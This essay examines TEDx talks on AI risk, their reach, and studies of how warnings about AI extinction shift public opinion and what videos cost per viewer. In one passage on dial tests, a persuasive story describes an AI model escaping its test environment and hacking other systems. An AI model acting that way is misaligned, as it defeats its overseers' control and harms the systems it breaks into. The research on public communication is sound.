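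Stadelmann prepared his talk carefully, whatever the faults of its argument. He had been developing the material for about two years when Tilman Slembeck invited him in January 2025, and he still put more than ten times as much effort into it as into any earlier talk. He was used to giving longer lectures with more slides and less story. He went through 12 versions of the slides and wrote out a script for the first time. For the last two weeks he rehearsed in every free minute and tried the talk on colleagues at least once a day. He writes that he felt like a boxer who had trained for months for one fight.

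At least one of his earlier points became less prominent in the TEDx script. In slides from October 2024, ZHAW Centre for AI (2024) named manipulation by algorithms "in the name of profit" as the immediate risk and proposed that regulators look at business models. The TEDx script gives "only two ways" to lose to AI. People may hand their decisions to a machine that is less competent than they think, or they may enjoy its conveniences so much that they never develop skills and character of their own.

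### Rose on a comfortable future

Daniel Rose has much the same two fears, but he has them because he expects AI to work. Rose, an American former automotive technician, was in the first year of a finance degree at I-Shou University in Taiwan when he spoke at TEDxISU in 2026. As Thuy Le reports in *The Hollow Paradise*, he began by saying that he had asked ChatGPT how to open a talk on the dangers of AI, and that it had told him to be authentic and not to mention its help.

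Rose describes a world in which AI has abolished hunger, disease, war and grief. He thinks people there would lose agency, struggle and connection as they delegate to AI in many small, convenient steps. The lost agency would include the freedom to choose a career that turns out to be a terrible mistake. Without struggle, in his view, achievements mean little. He expects connection to be lost because an AI companion never judges or leaves, whereas intimacy depends on someone who could leave but stays.

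Rose's concern is almost the reverse of the fear of extinction. Yudkowsky expects AI to do something its makers never wanted and leave nobody alive, while Rose describes a future in which everyone is alive and well and AI does exactly what people ask. The abundance of health, wealth and happiness that Armstrong hopes for is what troubles Rose, so success in alignment could bring his problem closer. It could still count as an existential risk in the broad sense if people permanently lost the ability to run their own lives. But unlike extinction, this future could be reversed if a bored or lonely population changed its mind while it still controlled the machines.

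Rose blurs this difference when he cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left industry to speak freely about the technology's risks, and researchers at Anthropic and DeepMind who discuss systems that nobody can reliably predict or control. Their warnings are mostly about AI that fails to do what people want. If they come true, the hollow paradise Rose describes may never exist.

Rose's case has a respected precedent in philosophy. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and argued that most would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. Rose's point about agency is persuasive for the same reason. His point about struggle is weaker, because people can choose their struggles. They train for marathons, and they still play chess although a phone can beat them. They don't need hardships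 such as disease as well, and a parent with a dying child would gladly give up any meaning that struggle provides.

Some of his evidence also needed stricter checking. Rose said that isolation, depression and disconnection have never been higher, although material life has improved, and that this is no coincidence. Nobody measured loneliness in most countries until recently, so nobody can know whether it was ever higher. Even a real increase would not show that comfort caused it. His remedies, which include transparent systems and tools that keep humans involved in decisions, are sensible but general, and a transparent AI could still make life too easy.

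### What open selection lets in

Thousands of separate organizers choose TEDx speakers, and the main advantage is that no single committee decides which view of AI the public should hear. Stadelmann and Etzioni could contradict the doomsayers under the same TEDx brand, and a first-year student could raise a question that extinction specialists tend to leave for later. A central panel of AI safety experts might have turned down all three, and the audience would have missed some good objections.

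These talks give viewers little help in telling researched claims from unresearched ones. Tuck both reports on the military and predicts that AI will kill us, but only his reporting has much research behind it. Booking professors would not solve this, since Stadelmann's confident forecast about the limits of AI matched the events of 2026 less closely than Tuck's remarks about defence contracts did.

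Publishing speakers' sources would help more. Stadelmann posted his script with 12 references, so anyone can see that he took his list of AI risks from a magazine's top ten and decided himself which were real and which were hypothetical. TED already advises organizers to collect an annotated script from every speaker, and organizers could link to it under the video.

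## Whom the talks reach and what they change

TED's standard licence normally limits a TEDx audience to 100, so a talk can reach many people only as a recording. Jay Tuck's talk had 2.7 million views by July 2019, which few talks can match. Nobody seems to have published viewing figures for a typical TEDx talk on AI risk, and the famous ones are a poor guide because people know of them as a result of their success.

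### From the hall to the viewer

An unknown speaker on TED's shared TEDx channel can reach an audience that would take years to build. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, got 1.6 million views from a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator, compared with just over 8,000 from all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But a popular creator's followers trust that creator's taste, while the TEDx channel carries thousands of unrelated talks, and a new one may go unnoticed.

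Many viewers also leave early. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch assumed, based on conversations with creators, that people watch about a third of a video on average. At that rate, the average viewer sees six minutes of an 18-minute talk, and most online viewers will miss any counter-arguments the speaker saves for the end.

TED's editors choose some TEDx recordings for TED.com, and volunteers can subtitle talks in other languages. A local group can also follow up with people who want to know more. This follow-up probably matters most for changing what people do, and it played a part in the most detailed first-hand account of a talk's effects.

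### A talk at Georgetown

A student at Georgetown University in Washington who gave a TEDx talk on effective altruism (EA) reported that more than twenty students got in touch after seeing it, either in the hall or on YouTube. Three of them said they were changing their career plans because of the talk. Three parents separately told the speaker that it had inspired them to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, and the campus EA group's website got many more visits. Everyone in the audience received a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to EA, and the student later saw a few people reading it on the lawn.

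One reader of the account noted that some people value an additional committed member of the movement at over $100,000. If the talk really produced three, its few minutes were worth over $300,000 by that estimate.

However, these numbers do not show what share of its audience the talk influenced. The student reported them, and people unmoved by a talk do not usually write to the speaker. Nobody knows how many people saw the recording or whether the three students went on to change careers. Some of those who wrote had already had similar thoughts, and at a university with an active EA group they might have found the movement anyway. There was no similar campus without a talk to compare with this one. The books also make the talk's effect harder to isolate, since anyone who read one spent hours with the ideas rather than minutes.

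The case is only an analogy for talks on AI risk, because the student left existential risk out. The student had too little time to explain it and hoped listeners would look up EA and find the argument from someone better placed to make it. Another difference is that a listener who wants to fight malaria can donate the same evening, while one who agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky that governments should ban large training runs can do little right away beyond writing to a representative.

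### How much to simplify

A former community manager of EA Israel decided not to name effective altruism in their TEDx talk. The speaker thought the name attracted hostility and did not want to spend a short talk defending positions they did not necessarily hold. The drawback was that interested listeners had no name to search for.

This speaker also replaced much of the movement's vocabulary. The talk compared charity to venture capital, in which investors accept many failures for a few enormous successes, instead of explaining expected value. The comparison is easy to grasp and conveys part of the idea. But venture capitalists find out within some years which of their companies succeeded and can correct their judgement, while nobody will ever find out whether a grant lowered the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred million, as in Nick Bostrom's example. A listener who learned expected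 value from this comparison would probably trust Bostrom's calculation too much.

It is tempting to present AI risk as a story. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, made a very popular film of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. A critic commenting on *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, the organisation's account of making the film, doubted that viewers realise how far the scenario rests on its writers' own intuitions. This problem is hard to avoid because a story needs dates and events, and adding vivid details makes it less likely to come true exactly as told.

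Talks also carry a reputational risk. The Georgetown student warned that a bad one could do the movement serious harm, and advised speakers to show their script to people inside and outside the movement. The student had never spoken in public before, was sick about twenty minutes before going on, and admitted to having probably made up a number on stage. An annotated script cannot prevent such errors, and they remain in the online recording.

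A speaker who refuses to simplify may reach only people who already agree. One author of a book on AI in education gives talks to teachers about using ChatGPT and ends each with a few words on the larger dangers. The author suspects that most of the teachers don't care or don't follow, but some leave more aware. A TEDx programme can have a similar effect, since its audience comes for several subjects and hears about extinction as one of them.

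### Yudkowsky's talk on the wrong channel

In 2023, TEDxKanke, a group in India, posted Yudkowsky's main-stage talk on its channel too early. The video soon became private, though a copy survived elsewhere.

Meanwhile, people on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, had begun to discuss his talk. One commenter wrongly told the others that it was a TEDx talk, then admitted to having looked only at the channel's name. A viewer who had made the same mistake called it "perhaps the worst TEDx talk I've seen" and feared that Yudkowsky's manner would turn people against the cause. Another replied that the audience in the hall had given him a standing ovation, perhaps because his lack of polish made him seem sincere. Someone else regretted the mix-up because many people would now mistake a credible TED talk for a "low credibility TEDx talk".

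These viewers knew a good deal about both AI and TED, and the TEDx name lowered their expectations even though the words were the same. The name may raise expectations among the general public. The Georgetown student counted the trusted brand among the advantages of TEDx, and a casual viewer may well not know that TED's staff did not choose the speaker. Such a viewer could trust a talk checked by one graduate student as much as one that TED prepared itself.

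### Experiments on warnings about AI

The closest thing to a test of a TEDx talk's effect was a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke for about 13 minutes on why superintelligence threatens extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put objections to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 present, who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

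These people's mean estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) chose the same range again, while 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. Of the fifteen who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

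The survey cannot separate the effect of the 13-minute talk from that of the conversation and questions, which a TEDx speaker would not have. Kestin's objections may have weakened the talk's effect, or strengthened it by giving Soares the chance to answer them. The audience was also unusual, having chosen an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its median estimate beforehand was around 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Newcomers changed their views the most at Harvard, and a TEDx audience would include more of them, but the Harvard newcomers were interested enough to come. Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the study, which had no control group. Some people may have given the answer that seemed expected.

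In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did use a control group, in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines about existential risk, each with a few lines of text, and the control group saw none. The headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Either increase is roughly what would result if one in four readers raised their rating by one point. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

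A whole talk gives more reasons than five headlines do, so it might have a larger effect on people who watch to the end. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. People continued to worry more about those harms than about extinction.

Nobody seems to have run a randomized test of a video about AI risk. The closest evidence is a study by Alexia Georgiadis for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks. According to *Paper Summary*, an undated account of the study, 500 American and Dutch adults each read an article or watched a video. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a significantly larger effect than articles. But in similar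 surveys reported in *AI X-risk in the News*, a Fox News article raised people's concern by 0.9 points on average and the video version by 0.7. Georgiadis's study also had no control group, and participants answered the same questions before and after, only minutes apart.

Even a long warning may not get its main point across. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed the answers of 97 Americans who had read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks. Afterwards these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether their views had changed about humans losing control of AI, the central fear in most of the talks. The researchers used different statements about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

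That study mainly tested whether language that describes AI as human-like affects opinion. Another 718 people read neutral articles with or without such language, and it made little or no immediate difference to their views. A speaker who says that an AI "wants" something may be careless, but the wording probably does not make the audience more afraid.

AI experts are harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), experts who read safety material became slightly more concerned, but the data were too weak to show that the reading caused the change.

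Some campaigners have concluded that extinction is the wrong subject for the general public. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which were the most and least compelling (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall. This is a fair test of a slogan but a poor test of a talk, because a speaker has up to 18 minutes to make a strange idea plausible, and because a message can change somebody's mind even if it ranks below one about children.

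Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers speakers a compromise. In July and August 2026 the firm ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to register their reactions as they listen. Conservatives and liberals of both sexes responded well to a story that began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe. Bostrom's Oxford talk was about extinction from the start. Building up to catastrophe suits a general audience, although it could leave people believing that extinction is just a larger version of losing a job.

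None of these researchers reported following up with participants weeks later. *Paper Summary* mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, and if that held at Harvard, a rise of six points would shrink to three. A change of opinion may not lead to action either. In recent experiments, persuasive chatbots led more people to sign petitions, but researchers found no correlation between the effects on behaviour and on attitudes.

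### What a viewer costs

Advocates who fund videos have tried to work out what they get for their money. In 2025 Chen and Abramovitch proposed the following measure, which they divided by the cost in dollars:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qₐ × Q_f × Q_m.

Qₐ is the importance of the audience, Q_f is how well the video conveys its message, and Q_m is how closely that message matches what the funder wants people to hear. They estimated that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about ten unadjusted minutes per dollar.

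A TEDx talk can fall on either side of these figures. Suppose that a speaker spends 100 hours on a 15-minute talk, that an hour of the speaker's time is worth $50, and that viewers watch a third of the video. With 10,000 views,

10,000 × 5 minutes ÷ $5,000 = 10 viewer-minutes per dollar,

so the speaker might as well have paid people to watch. With Tuck's 2.7 million views, the same effort yields 2,700. Both figures leave out the quality weights and the organizers' unpaid work. A speaker who cannot predict which talks will spread therefore has very little idea what the effort will return.

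The weights add to the problem. In the discussion of *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, one creator corrected the figures for his short videos and got 389 minutes per dollar instead of the 18 listed. Abramovitch defended the higher cost on the list because it included unpaid time. The creator also objected to the high value placed on the audience of Robert Miles, an early maker of AI safety videos. Abramovitch replied that everyone he had asked named Miles first. He added that three people had told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, so the evidence for changed careers, as at Georgetown, is three people's own accounts.

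80,000 Hours has better figures for its costs. Its first two long films cost about $160,000 and $174,000 respectively, including staff time, according to the organisation's own account (Messinger, 2025). By December 2025 they had 8.9 million and 2.7 million views. An hour of viewing cost about 11 cents for the first and 40 cents for the second. Messinger partly credits constant testing of titles and thumbnails, which a TEDx speaker presumably cannot do on TED's channel. A newsletter with 500,000 recipients also helped the first film.

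Messinger thought an hour of viewing might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the organisation's website, and had no good data on whether the films changed anyone's behaviour. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act.

A TEDx organizer could find out more at little expense. The organizer could ask a random half of the ticket holders a few questions before the event, ask the other half the same questions afterwards, and write to everyone a month later to ask what they had done since. The other talks on the programme might also affect the answers, but few are likely to change anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.
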